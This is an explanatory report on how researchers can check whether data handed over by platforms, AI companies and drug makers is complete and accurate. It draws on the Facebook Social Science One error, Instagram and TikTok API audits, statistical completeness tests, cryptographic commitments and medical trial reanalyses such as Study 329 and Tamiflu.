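When a company hands over data, researchers still have to find out whether any are missing. The company may not know. In September 2021, after academics had been using a dataset from Facebook for two years, the company admitted that it lacked about half of Facebook's US users.

### Half of Facebook's US users

Facebook made the dataset for Social Science One, an academic commission. It covered links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times and showed how many users viewed, clicked or reshared each one, broken down by age, gender and, in the United States, political leaning. *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021) analysed a version with 41.7 million links.

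Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the error. He compared the dataset with figures Facebook had released to the public, Feinberg reports in *The Independent*. Those figures came from the company's Widely Viewed Content Report and didn't match the dataset, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). Facebook had left out everyone whose political leaning it couldn't detect. The remaining people engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

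ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) reports that Facebook apologised by email and on a call with 47 people. At least 110 researchers had received the flawed data. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes Gary King, a founder of Social Science One, who thought the error would hardly matter for some studies but could be serious for others.

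Bailey and colleagues had presented their paper two weeks before the news broke, and afterwards added a warning that it described only half of US users. Their comparisons between liberals and conservatives should still be fairly reliable, since those required users to have a political score anyway. Their totals and their comparisons between age groups are more doubtful, because the missing users may have behaved differently.

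Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their analysis on corrected data in *Addendum to: Research note*. They had originally found that 10% of the clicks in the dataset went to fake news. With the missing users restored, the share fell to 7%, compared with 2.5% in a representative panel run by the research firm Nielsen. The dataset had therefore overstated the share of clicks going to fake news about fourfold before the correction and about threefold afterwards.

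Most of that overstatement came from a rule that Facebook had disclosed. Facebook included only links with at least 100 public shares, and fake news is more common among links that people share publicly. A documented restriction can distort a result more than a hidden mistake, so researchers should measure the effect of both.

The team's first paper already included a sign of the error. When Allen and colleagues applied Facebook's selection of links to the Nielsen panel, they got 7%, but Facebook's own data gave 10%. They couldn't tell at the time whether the gap had a harmless cause, such as a difference between phones and computers. The gap disappeared once Facebook restored the missing users.

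For this figure, the error had made Facebook look worse than it was. That fits an honest mistake better than a cover-up, and it means researchers can't rely on a company's self-interest to catch its errors.

### What Instagram and TikTok showed to two test accounts

Giglietto had a published report to compare the data with, but Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer, computer scientists at the University of St. Gallen, collected their own comparison data. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), they used sock-puppet accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok recommended, then looked for the same posts in the tools the companies offer researchers.

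They ran one account on each service. The Instagram account followed US political figures and media from July 16 to November 6, 2024, around the presidential election. The TikTok account followed German parties and political media from January 8 to February 25, 2025, around the federal election. A language model picked out relevant posts, and the accounts liked them, which influenced the posts they were shown next. Software saved each post as it appeared, along with all the information sent with it. The accounts collected more than 4,000 posts.

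Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer searched for these posts in the research tools. This was simple on TikTok, whose tool accepts the number in a video's web address. Meta's tool uses different identifiers, so they had to look up each account and then search for the caption. They manually checked 79 posts without captions and 35 with duplicate captions.

They conclude that researchers could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

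#### Small accounts

The Instagram figure depends on Meta's minimum number of followers. Bekavac and Mayer applied three successive minimums to the accounts behind the posts they had seen:

| Minimum followers | When it applied | Posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 to November 2025 | 11.45% |
| 100 | Since November 10, 2025 | 2.47% |

The often-quoted 49.35% was calculated from follower counts and a rule that Meta has since relaxed twice. It's fair evidence of what researchers lacked during the 2024 election, but it greatly overstates what the follower rule excludes now. It also shows how much a company can change a dataset by moving one threshold.

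#### Posts that disappeared

On TikTok, the main problem was that posts became unavailable over time. By February 17, 2025, 17.7% of the collected posts were no longer on the service, and by March 4 the share had risen to 23.3%. Depending on the date of the check, 32.5–42% of the unavailable posts had passed 100,000 plays, and 7–9.6% had passed a million.

By the last check, 46% of political posts had disappeared, compared with 21% of the rest. The published percentages fit a sample of 784 TikTok posts, which would mean fewer than 100 political ones. Even that few would make chance an unlikely explanation. But the language model was instructed to assess how strongly a video supported one party, Alternative for Germany (AfD), so the result may not hold for political videos in general.

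Bekavac and Palmieri write in their commentary on the audit that posts often disappeared because they broke TikTok's rules. The audit can't establish that, because TikTok doesn't give reasons for the disappearances. Some users probably deleted their videos or made their accounts private, and campaigners may have removed posts after the vote on February 23.

Stories and live streams are missing. Both tools add new material after a delay, and by then these formats have usually disappeared. Bekavac and Mayer inferred this from the companies' documentation, because their accounts recorded only ordinary posts.

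#### Missing fields

Researchers also get less information about each post than a user's browser receives. TikTok's tool provided 32 fields, while its website sent 186 to the browser. Other researchers made that comparison in July 2023, so it may be out of date. Bekavac and Mayer themselves counted the fields for an Instagram post and found 236 in the browser and 100 in Meta's tool.

Many of the missing fields are probably useless for research, but some have names that suggest they record whether Instagram detected AI-made content, reviewed a post or made it harder to share. Someone checking whether a protective measure works would need this information. The companies don't document these fields, so researchers can only guess what they record.

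#### How far the results apply

Two accounts are enough to show a gap between what users receive and what researchers can retrieve, but not to measure it for all users. Both were set up as adult men in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, and both looked for political content. Bekavac and Mayer reply that they needed the accounts only to compare the two sets of posts. That is a good answer to the objection that a test account doesn't behave like a person, but the size of the gap still depends on the account, because one that is shown more small creators will have more posts missing.

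Neither company seems to have answered the audit publicly. Both did respond in October 2025, when the European Commission preliminarily found that their procedures and tools often left researchers with "partial or unreliable data", in the words of SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Meta disagreed that it had broken the law (RTÉ, *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*). TikTok said it was committed to transparency but wanted clarity about overlapping EU rules on data (Board Stewardship, *European Commission Flags Meta & TikTok For Transparency Breaches*). On November 30, 2026, the Commission announced that it had made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding. These concern how users report illegal content and appeal decisions, and the announcement does not mention data for researchers (European Commission,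 *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

### Why the missing posts matter most

Platforms remove posts that break their rules, so the posts most relevant to a safety claim are among the most likely to disappear. Researchers who study only the remaining posts will underestimate how much rule-breaking content users saw.

Suppose that 1% of the posts people saw were harmful. By the time researchers collect the data, 80% of the harmful posts are gone, along with 20% of the others. Of every 100 original posts, 79.4 remain and 0.2 of those are harmful, which is about 0.25%. The share of harmful posts in the dataset is therefore about a quarter of the share people saw, even though every record is genuine.

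Privacy is a serious reason to make researchers erase deleted posts, since someone who deletes an embarrassing video has good reason to want it gone from university computers too. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever is no longer available, and Meta sends them lists of records to delete. A platform could respect these deletions and still publish how many posts it removed each day, for what reason and after how many views. Researchers could then correct their estimates without keeping the deleted posts.

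### Five tests for a new dataset

Researchers can run most of the following tests before their main analysis. They should get permission for the tests in the data-access agreement, because the company's standard terms may forbid them. Meta and TikTok both restrict combining their research data with data from elsewhere and prohibit scraping outside their official tools. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that their audit may have conflicted with these terms.

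#### Compare the totals

Giglietto's test takes the least effort. Researchers add up the records and compare the total with a figure the company has already published, using the same dates, countries and units.

For example, OpenAI reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A random 1% sample of users from the same week should contain about 8 million people, about 12,000 of them labelled as having such conversations. Random variation would rarely change that count by more than about 220. If the sample had only 9,000 labelled users, either the sample would be incomplete or OpenAI would have calculated its published figure differently.

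A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the company may have produced both numbers from the same faulty records.

#### Compare with an independent sample

A sample that the company didn't supply can reveal errors common to all of the company's own figures. The Nielsen panel did this for the Facebook data. Researchers need to apply the company's selection rules to the independent sample before comparing it with the company's data, or they will mistake a known restriction for an error.

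Researchers can also ask for a random sample and compare it with data from the company's regular research tool, but companies often don't provide one. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), which measures misinformation on several platforms, reports that only LinkedIn supplied the random sample of posts that its researchers had requested under the Digital Services Act. TikTok and YouTube gave access to their research tools instead, and the researchers had to do extra work to get comparable results.

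Values can be wrong even when no records are missing. *Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025) compared the numbers in TikTok's research tool with those the service displays. According to Bekavac and Mayer's summary, engagement figures were often significantly lower in the tool. TikTok acknowledges that its archived counts can lag by up to ten days, so a researcher who uses them to measure how fast a dangerous video spread could easily get the wrong answer.

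#### Look for records known to exist

Researchers can also collect records they know are real and check whether the company supplied them. Users can donate their histories, or testers can use an unusual sentence in conversations with a chatbot and later search the supplied data for it.

*Tiktok's Research API* describes a large test of this kind, in which the nonprofit AI Forensics took 260,000 TikTok video links from donated histories and asked the research tool for each video's details. When a batch of 100 failed, the team queried the videos one at a time, which took 64 days because TikTok allows only 1,000 requests a day. In a second test, the team collected 100 videos a day from German feeds for a week and asked the tool for recent videos by the same creators. It then checked on the website that the videos were still public, so that it didn't count deleted videos as errors.

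The arithmetic is the same as for a classifier's false alarms. If a company has lost a share m of its records at random, the chance of finding at least one missing among n known records is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 5% of records are missing, checking for 60 known records gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.954). If 1% are missing, the same chance requires checking for about 300.

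This test detects gaps better than it measures them. If 3 of 60 known records are missing, the best estimate of the missing share is 5%, but the true share could be between about 1% and 14%. The records also have to be independent, because sixty messages from one person count as little more than one record if the data are missing all records from some users, as Facebook's were.

#### Rerun the labels

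If the dataset includes labels, researchers can rerun the company's classifier on a random sample of records and compare the results with the supplied labels. Language models sometimes label the same text differently on a second try, so researchers should run the classifier twice to see how much disagreement is normal. A larger difference may mean that the company used another version of the classifier or changed labels afterwards. Agreement shows only that the labels came from this classifier, and their accuracy still depends on its error rates.

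A purely random sample is inefficient for finding rare problems. Suppose a classifier flagged 0.2% of users and someone removed a quarter of the flags. That would change 0.05% of all labels, and a random sample of 300 users would have a 14% chance of including at least one affected user. Researchers should therefore sample heavily from unflagged users with high classifier scores, since users whose flags were removed would be in that group.

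#### Record changes between deliveries

Companies update their datasets, sometimes without saying what they changed. Bailey and colleagues worked only on Facebook's servers, as their agreement required, and hadn't saved an earlier version. When they found that the data covered a longer period than the original description stated, they couldn't verify exactly what else had changed.

For each delivery, researchers should write down the date, the number of records per day and category, and the results of a few standard calculations. If the contract allows, they should also save each file's checksum, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. These notes contain no personal data, so researchers can usually keep them after deleting the records. If a later delivery contains fewer flagged conversations for last March than an earlier one did, they can ask why.

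### Gaps that aren't random

The figures of 60 and 300 hold only if every record is equally likely to be missing. Real gaps usually have a cause, and the cause often affects some records much more than others.

The Facebook error would have been very easy to find by checking whether randomly chosen users were in the data. If half of all users are missing, the chance that five random users are all present is 3%. But researchers who recruited volunteers through political pages could have checked 1,000 of them and found every one in the data, because Facebook had dropped only the people without a detectable political leaning.

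Small gaps can matter even more. Suppose a chatbot company leaves out every user with signs of suicidal planning, who make up 0.15% of all users. The dataset would be useless for checking the claim, even though it would be 99.85% complete. A random sample of 60 from all users would have about a 9% chance of including at least one of those left out, and researchers would need to sample about 2,000 to raise that chance to 95%.

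Researchers need to check the supplied data against known records of the kind that the company might have lost or removed. For a social network, these include posts that disappeared quickly, posts from small accounts and posts that users reported. Researchers should calculate the share of records missing from each group separately, because a low overall share can hide a high one in the group that matters. They will still miss gaps they didn't think of, which is a reason to run the other tests as well.

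### Secure systems, privacy noise and commitments

Technical tools can protect users' privacy during a check and make some kinds of tampering harder, but they prove less about the data than their names might suggest.

| Tool | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processing environment | Who analysed the data, and that the results came from the copy in the system | That the company put every record into the system |
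| Differential privacy | That results reveal very little about any one record | That the records behind the results are complete |
| Cryptographic commitment | That nobody changed the data after a certain date | That the data were complete and true on that date |

#### Secure processing environments

If a third party runs the secure processing environment and keeps good logs, later reviewers can see which version of the data and which code produced a result. This settles many arguments about mistakes in the analysis.

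The environment in which researchers work can also make the data harder to check. Bekavac and Mayer describe environments where researchers may need approval for their code and outputs and can't freely bring in outside data. Without outside data, researchers can't check whether records they already know about are in the supplied data. The operator should let them upload a list of these records and should report back only how many it found.

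#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a method of adding random noise to results so that outsiders can't tell whether they include a particular record. In its simplest form, the method guarantees that, for every possible result:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise. If one record can change a count by at most one, adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale b gives ε = 1/b. With a scale of 5, ε is 0.2, so including a record makes any result at most 22% more likely.

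Facebook added Laplace noise with a scale of 5 to public share counts when it selected links with at least 100 shares. A link with only 90 shares needed noise of +10 or more to be included, which happens about 7% of the time (½ × e^(−10/5)). Facebook also added a different kind of noise to the counts of views, clicks and other actions.

Researchers can still compare large totals, because the noise usually matters less for them. Suppose each of 10,000 links has about 1,000 clicks, and the noise has a standard deviation of 40. Nobody could notice if one link had lost 10 clicks, or 1% of its total. But all the links together have about 10 million clicks, with noise of only about 4,000 (40 × √10,000), so a 1% loss across all of them, or 100,000 clicks, would be obvious.

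They can't check the noisy data for individual known records, however, because the noise is meant to hide whether a record is there. Someone has to run that test on the original data before the noise is added. The noise averages out to zero, so it also can't explain or repair a gap like Facebook's, where half the users were missing.

#### Cryptographic commitments

A company could also commit to a fixed version of its dataset before anyone asks a question about it. It would run each record, together with a secret random number, through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing the record changes the code, and nobody can feasibly find another record with the same code. The company would then combine the codes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single code remained, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. Publishing the final code would commit the company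 to every record without revealing any of them.

An auditor could later choose records at random and ask the company for each one, along with its random number and the neighbouring codes needed to recalculate the published code. With 20 million conversations, each record would require only 25 neighbouring codes. If the company had changed or lost 1% of the records since the commitment, the auditor would have a 95% chance of detecting this with 300 random requests, without needing any outside records.

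The method also handles deletions. When a user deletes a conversation, the company destroys the text and the random number but keeps the code. The company can no longer open that record, but the auditor can count how many records have been deleted. Web security already relies on Merkle trees in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets anyone check which security certificates have been issued for a website.

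A company could leave out embarrassing conversations before committing to the rest, or commit to a log that lacks failures its software never recorded. Committing daily would help, because staff would have less time to work out which records would be embarrassing. Users could also check that the company had included their own conversations, although few would.

All three tools apply only after the company has written its log. Evidence about whether that log is complete and accurate has to come from another source, such as a donated chat history, a police report or an employee who saw what the software left out.

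### Companies that behave differently under audit

The data can also be complete and accurate but cover only a period when the company behaved better than usual. For example, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests in the United States, but when researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on the road in 2013, one model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its software detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions while it lasted, so the laboratory's accurate measurements didn't reflect ordinary driving.

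Predictable checks can lead to the same response without any special software. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou studied American air-quality monitors that take a reading every sixth day, on a schedule known in advance. Satellite data showed significantly worse air on unmonitored days. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have contributed to the pattern along with polluting firms.

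Auditors can also misreport data. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors in this group falsely reported plants as compliant 80% less often, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

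A company that can choose the sample may not need to change its behaviour to look safe. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2020), Kazuto Fukuchi, Satoshi Hara and Takanori Maehara showed how a company could select real decisions that make a biased system look fair but still resemble a random sample. Statistical tests had difficulty detecting the manipulation. The same method could make a chatbot's replies look safer than they are. The defence is to let the auditor choose the records, ideally after the company has committed to the full set.

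Platforms can also learn what outsiders look for. Reuters reported in December 2025, based on internal documents, that Meta staff had identified the search terms people in Japan used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the scams they found. Meta replied that there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads, and users did benefit from each removal. But anyone who judged the problem by those searches would have overestimated how much it had shrunk.

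Researchers can make this harder by keeping their search terms and test accounts secret, varying the dates and requesting records from before the company knew about the audit. If the rate of bad responses is much lower after the company learned of the audit than before, they should use the earlier rate to check the original claim and ask what changed.

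## What independent reanalysis found in medicine and public health

For decades, outsiders have obtained the data behind published medical claims and reanalysed them. The best-known reanalyses overturned the original claim, which is partly why they are well known. Others confirmed the original result or ended with two teams disagreeing about what the same records showed.

### Study 329 and paroxetine

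In 2001 a journal article concluded that paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil, was "generally well tolerated and effective" in adolescents with depression. The evidence came from Study 329, a trial in which SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), compared paroxetine with a placebo and an older antidepressant in 275 patients aged 12 to 18. In 2002 a reviewer at the US drug regulator, the FDA, called Study 329 a failed trial, according to Doshi (2015) in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*. That year American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents.

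The reanalysis came out of an initiative that asks companies to correct misreported trials and encourages outsiders to do so if the companies won't. Its researchers approached GSK on June 14, 2013, and GSK showed no intention of correcting the article. According to *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), GSK approved the researchers' analysis plan that December and gave them remote access to patient records. After further negotiation, the access covered about 77,000 pages of case report forms, in which doctors had recorded what happened to each patient. The reanalysis appeared 27 months after the first request.

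The team needed the trial's protocol, the plan written before it began, to judge whether the drug worked. The protocol named two main outcomes and six secondary ones, and paroxetine did not significantly beat the placebo on any of them. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. The difference was 1.6 points, and the protocol had set 4 as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. These figures agreed with the company's internal report. The positive results in the 2001 article came from four measures that weren't in the protocol.

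Nine of the original authors replied in a letter, reproduced by Healy (2015) in *Study 329*, that they had added the measures before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment, because specialists had come to doubt that the main rating scale suited young people. That would be a legitimate reason, and GSK's report also mentions an analysis plan from about two months before the treatments were revealed. But the reanalysts repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of that plan and never received any.

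The results on harm changed much more, because they depended on how people had labelled events. The company's coding system classified most suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability".

| Source | Suicidal or self-injuring patients, paroxetine (of 93) | Placebo (of 87) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 2 | 0.02 |

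The last column comes from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, and gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. Le Noury and colleagues ran no such tests on harms, and the original authors objected that the reanalysts demanded strict statistics for benefits and none for harms. The objection is fair, but a test would have helped the reanalysts. Their count does involve judgement. It includes the weeks when patients were coming off the drug, and they name three patients whose cases others might code differently.

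The team had time to check the forms of only 93 patients, mostly those who had dropped out. This took about a thousand hours because the system showed one page at a time and didn't allow printing. The company's list omitted 14% of the harmful events recorded in these forms for patients on paroxetine and 13% for those on placebo. Because these shares were about equal, the labels probably distorted the comparison more than the missing entries did.

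GSK stood by the 2001 article as a statement of its authors' "honestly-held views". In 2012, before the reanalysis, the company had agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents. The journal attached its first warning to the article in September 2025, ten years after the reanalysis and shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, when the journal's review was still open (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026).

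### Tamiflu and the full study reports

Governments stockpiled Roche's flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) because they believed it prevented serious complications. Much of the evidence came from a company-sponsored analysis by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues (2003), which pooled ten trials, most of them unpublished. Among patients with confirmed flu, 0.7% of those who took the drug went to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those who took a placebo.

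Reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, began trying to check this in 2009. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012), three of them described how they had failed to get the full study reports from Roche, which are the detailed accounts of each trial that companies write for regulators. An analysis by a German health technology institute, summarised in *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, found that study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items needed to judge a trial, compared with 46% for journal articles.

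According to Torjesen (2014), in *Cochrane review questions effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors*, the campaign for the drug companies' data, which the *BMJ* joined, lasted four and a half years. GSK handed over its reports on zanamivir in early 2013, and Roche had handed over its reports on a similar drug, oseltamivir, by that September.

In *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) used 107 study reports instead of journal articles. They analysed 46 trials with more than 24,000 participants. In adults, oseltamivir shortened symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It caused nausea in one extra patient in 28 and vomiting in one extra patient in 22.

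Even with complete trial reports, researchers could not determine the effect on pneumonia, which none of the trials had defined. The pneumonia rate fell by one percentage point when researchers counted unconfirmed cases, but the fall was not statistically significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.

Roche disagreed with the conclusions and called the methods "often unclear and inappropriate", according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues published a rival analysis of patient-level data from Roche's trials. A foundation funded the analysis with a grant from Roche. It found that 0.6% of infected patients on the drug went to hospital, compared with 1.7% on the placebo, a result close to the original claim.

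The two teams differed mainly in whom they counted. Dobson and colleagues emphasised patients with confirmed flu, while the Cochrane team counted everyone treated. Counting everyone suits a doctor who prescribes without waiting for a test. It also avoids a possible bias from how the trials diagnosed flu. They relied partly on a rise in antibodies, which fewer patients on oseltamivir had. The drug may therefore have changed who qualified as "infected", which would make it unfair to compare infected patients across the two trial groups.

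Later evidence on hospital admissions has mostly supported Cochrane. I.M. Matters' *Oseltamivir didn't reduce hospitalization risk from influenza, did have adverse effects* (2023) reports that a 2023 analysis of 15 trials in infected outpatients found no significant reduction. For high-risk patients, though, the analysis's result was compatible with anything from a two-thirds reduction to a modest increase, judging from figures in an AAFP summary. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* notes that observational studies consistently link the drug to fewer deaths among severely ill patients, but randomised trials have not tested this.

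### Two teams and Medtronic's bone-growth protein

Medtronic's Infuse contains rhBMP-2, a protein that makes bone grow. Surgeons use it to fuse vertebrae without taking bone from the patient's hip. In 2011 Eugene Carragee and colleagues reviewed 13 industry-sponsored studies in which 780 patients had received the protein. The published articles had attributed no adverse events to the protein. Using regulators' documents and other sources, Carragee's team estimated that 10–50% of patients had complications, depending on the type of surgery.

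In August 2011, Medtronic agreed to give Yale University all its trial data and $2.5 million for a review. Yale chose two teams, from the University of York in England and Oregon Health & Science University, which worked separately and published together in June 2013. The process took 22 months, less than half as long as the dispute over Tamiflu, probably because Medtronic cooperated from the start.

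| | York (Simmonds and colleagues) | Oregon (Fu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion after two years | 12% higher with the protein | Similar with protein or hip bone |
| Pain or disability after two years | Slightly better, but too little to matter | Similar |
| Risk of cancer, relative to hip bone | 1.98 times (0.86 to 4.54) | 3.45 times (1.98 to 6.00) |

Both teams found no meaningful clinical advantage over a bone graft, but they differed on cancer risk. York called the evidence inconclusive because its confidence interval included no increase in risk. Oregon reported an increased risk after two years but warned that there were few cases, of many different kinds. The teams had made different choices about which trials and comparisons to include. Their intervals overlap from 1.98 to 4.54, so the results don't contradict each other, but the two papers give different impressions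 of the danger.

The Oregon team also concluded that early articles had misrepresented the benefits and harms of Infuse. Medtronic maintained that the product was safe and effective for its approved uses.

With one reanalysis, readers can't tell how much of the result comes from the data and how much from the analysts' choices. Paying a second team to analyze the same data is a cheap way to find out, since getting the data is the hard part. Yale kept its project going, and other companies have since shared trial data through it.

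### The Harvard Six Cities study

The Six Cities study, by Douglas Dockery and colleagues (1993), followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other factors, it found that people in the most polluted city were 26% more likely to die during the study than people in the cleanest. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used this result to propose limits on fine particles, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the researchers' records. Harvard refused to publish them because the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

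The two sides resolved their dispute through the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry jointly fund. Harvard agreed to open the records to a team the institute would choose. The institute selected Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and his colleagues, who also reanalysed a larger study by the American Cancer Society. They began by comparing samples of the computer files with the original questionnaires and death certificates, a step that most reanalyses skip.

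Their report came out in July 2000, about three years after the dispute began. They found few errors, and correcting them raised the estimated increase in deaths from 26% to 28%. The link between pollution and deaths remained when they analysed the data in many other ways. They also found that the link was stronger among people with less education, and that in the Cancer Society's data it weakened when they allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant.

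Joint funding made the result hard for either side to dismiss, and the confidential records never became public. But the reanalysis couldn't remove the study's main limitation, its small sample of six cities. Some other difference between the cities might explain part of the gap in deaths, and only studies of other places could address that.

### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals can sometimes check a vendor's claim without asking for the vendor's data. Epic, which supplies medical-records software to many American hospitals, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In its documents, Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

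Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019. They measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

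Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to their hospital, which it said customers should do before using it. Tuning the alert threshold could have reduced false alarms or missed cases, but it couldn't have raised the area under the curve of 0.63, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A better defence is that the Michigan team defined sepsis differently from Epic, so part of the gap between their results may come from the labels, as with the classifiers behind chatbot statistics.

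Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found another explanation. They scored the model on about 77,000 stays using predictions from different stages:

| Predictions included | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors order cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, and the model could pick up signs of that suspicion from the records. It looked accurate if researchers counted predictions it made after doctors had recognized the infection. A developer could honestly report a figure like 0.87 even though the warning would often come too late to help.

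Despite its poor accuracy in one hospital, the model was useful elsewhere. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of its alerts with 598 emergency patients at a hospital system in Ohio. When staff could see the alerts, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours when they couldn't. The trial combined the alerts with a pharmacist's help, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

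Epic revised the model in 2022, reduced its reliance on antibiotic orders and recommended training it on each hospital's own records. The 2024 Michigan study used older records, so its figures don't describe the revised version. Local training should improve accuracy, but hospitals no longer run the same model, so each one has to repeat the check.

### How often a reanalysis changes the conclusion

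Famous cases can't show how often published results are wrong, because people rarely write about a reanalysis that changed nothing. Shanil Ebrahim, John Ioannidis and colleagues (2014) searched for all published reanalyses of randomised trials and found 37. In 13 of them (35%), the reanalysts reached a different conclusion about which patients to treat. Nine of the 13 supported treating more patients, one supported treating fewer, and three supported treating different patients.

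Only five of the 37 reanalyses came from entirely independent authors. The rest involved someone from the original team, who may be more inclined to find a new use for a treatment than a mistake in the first paper. The 35% figure also shouldn't be applied to trials in general, since a reanalysis that reaches a new conclusion is easier to publish.

Florian Naudet and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by choosing the trials first. They requested the data behind 37 trials published in the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which both required authors to share data, and received enough to reanalyze 17. They fully reproduced the main results of 14. Two others contained errors that didn't change the conclusion, and one article described its methods too vaguely for the team to repeat them.

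None of the 17 conclusions was overturned, which is reassuring about the arithmetic. But with a sample this small, the true share of conclusions that would fail reanalysis could be as high as about one in six. The researchers who shared data may also have been more careful than those who didn't. And Naudet's team mostly repeated the published analysis, which would not have exposed a problem like the one in Study 329, where the numbers were right but the choice of outcomes was flawed.

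### How much shared trial data gets used

Since 2013, drug companies have offered patient-level data from thousands of trials through online platforms. Demand was low at first. Ann Marie Navar and colleagues (2016) counted 3,255 trials on three platforms at the end of 2015. By then, researchers had submitted 234 proposals, requested about 16% of the trials, and published almost nothing from the data, although the platforms were only about two years old. Most applicants wanted to answer new questions rather than check the original results.

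Access is less certain outside these platforms. Naudet argues in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* that leading journals' rules are inadequate because they require authors to state a data-sharing plan but don't ensure that they share any data.

The platforms may be useful despite low demand, because a company that knows outsiders could check a trial may report it more carefully, and a count of requests wouldn't show that effect. But access alone clearly produces few checks. The work is slow, usually unpaid and unlikely to help a career if the original result holds up. For example, in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (November 2026), Kennedy describes spending more than 200 hours on FDA, trial and court documents to show that a leading journal had presented an antidepressant trial as positive when the FDA had judged it negative.

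### Hostile reanalysis

Some people request data in order to make an inconvenient result go away. Almost any finding offers the chance, because an analyst can change the exclusions, the outcome or the adjustments. Suppose an effect is real, and each reasonable alternative analysis has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. If a critic tries ten alternatives, the chance that at least one comes out non-significant is:

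1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The real chance is lower because analyses of the same data tend to agree. But outside critics can disclose results selectively, as companies can, and a critic who reports only the failure can make a sound result look fragile.

Industries have used demands for data to challenge health research. Annamaria Baba and colleagues (2005) used internal documents to trace how tobacco companies had supported American laws on access to research data, which they hoped to use against studies of passive smoking. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data outsiders couldn't check. The rule would have counted against research like the Six Cities study, even though independent experts had already verified that study. A federal court threw out the rule weeks later.

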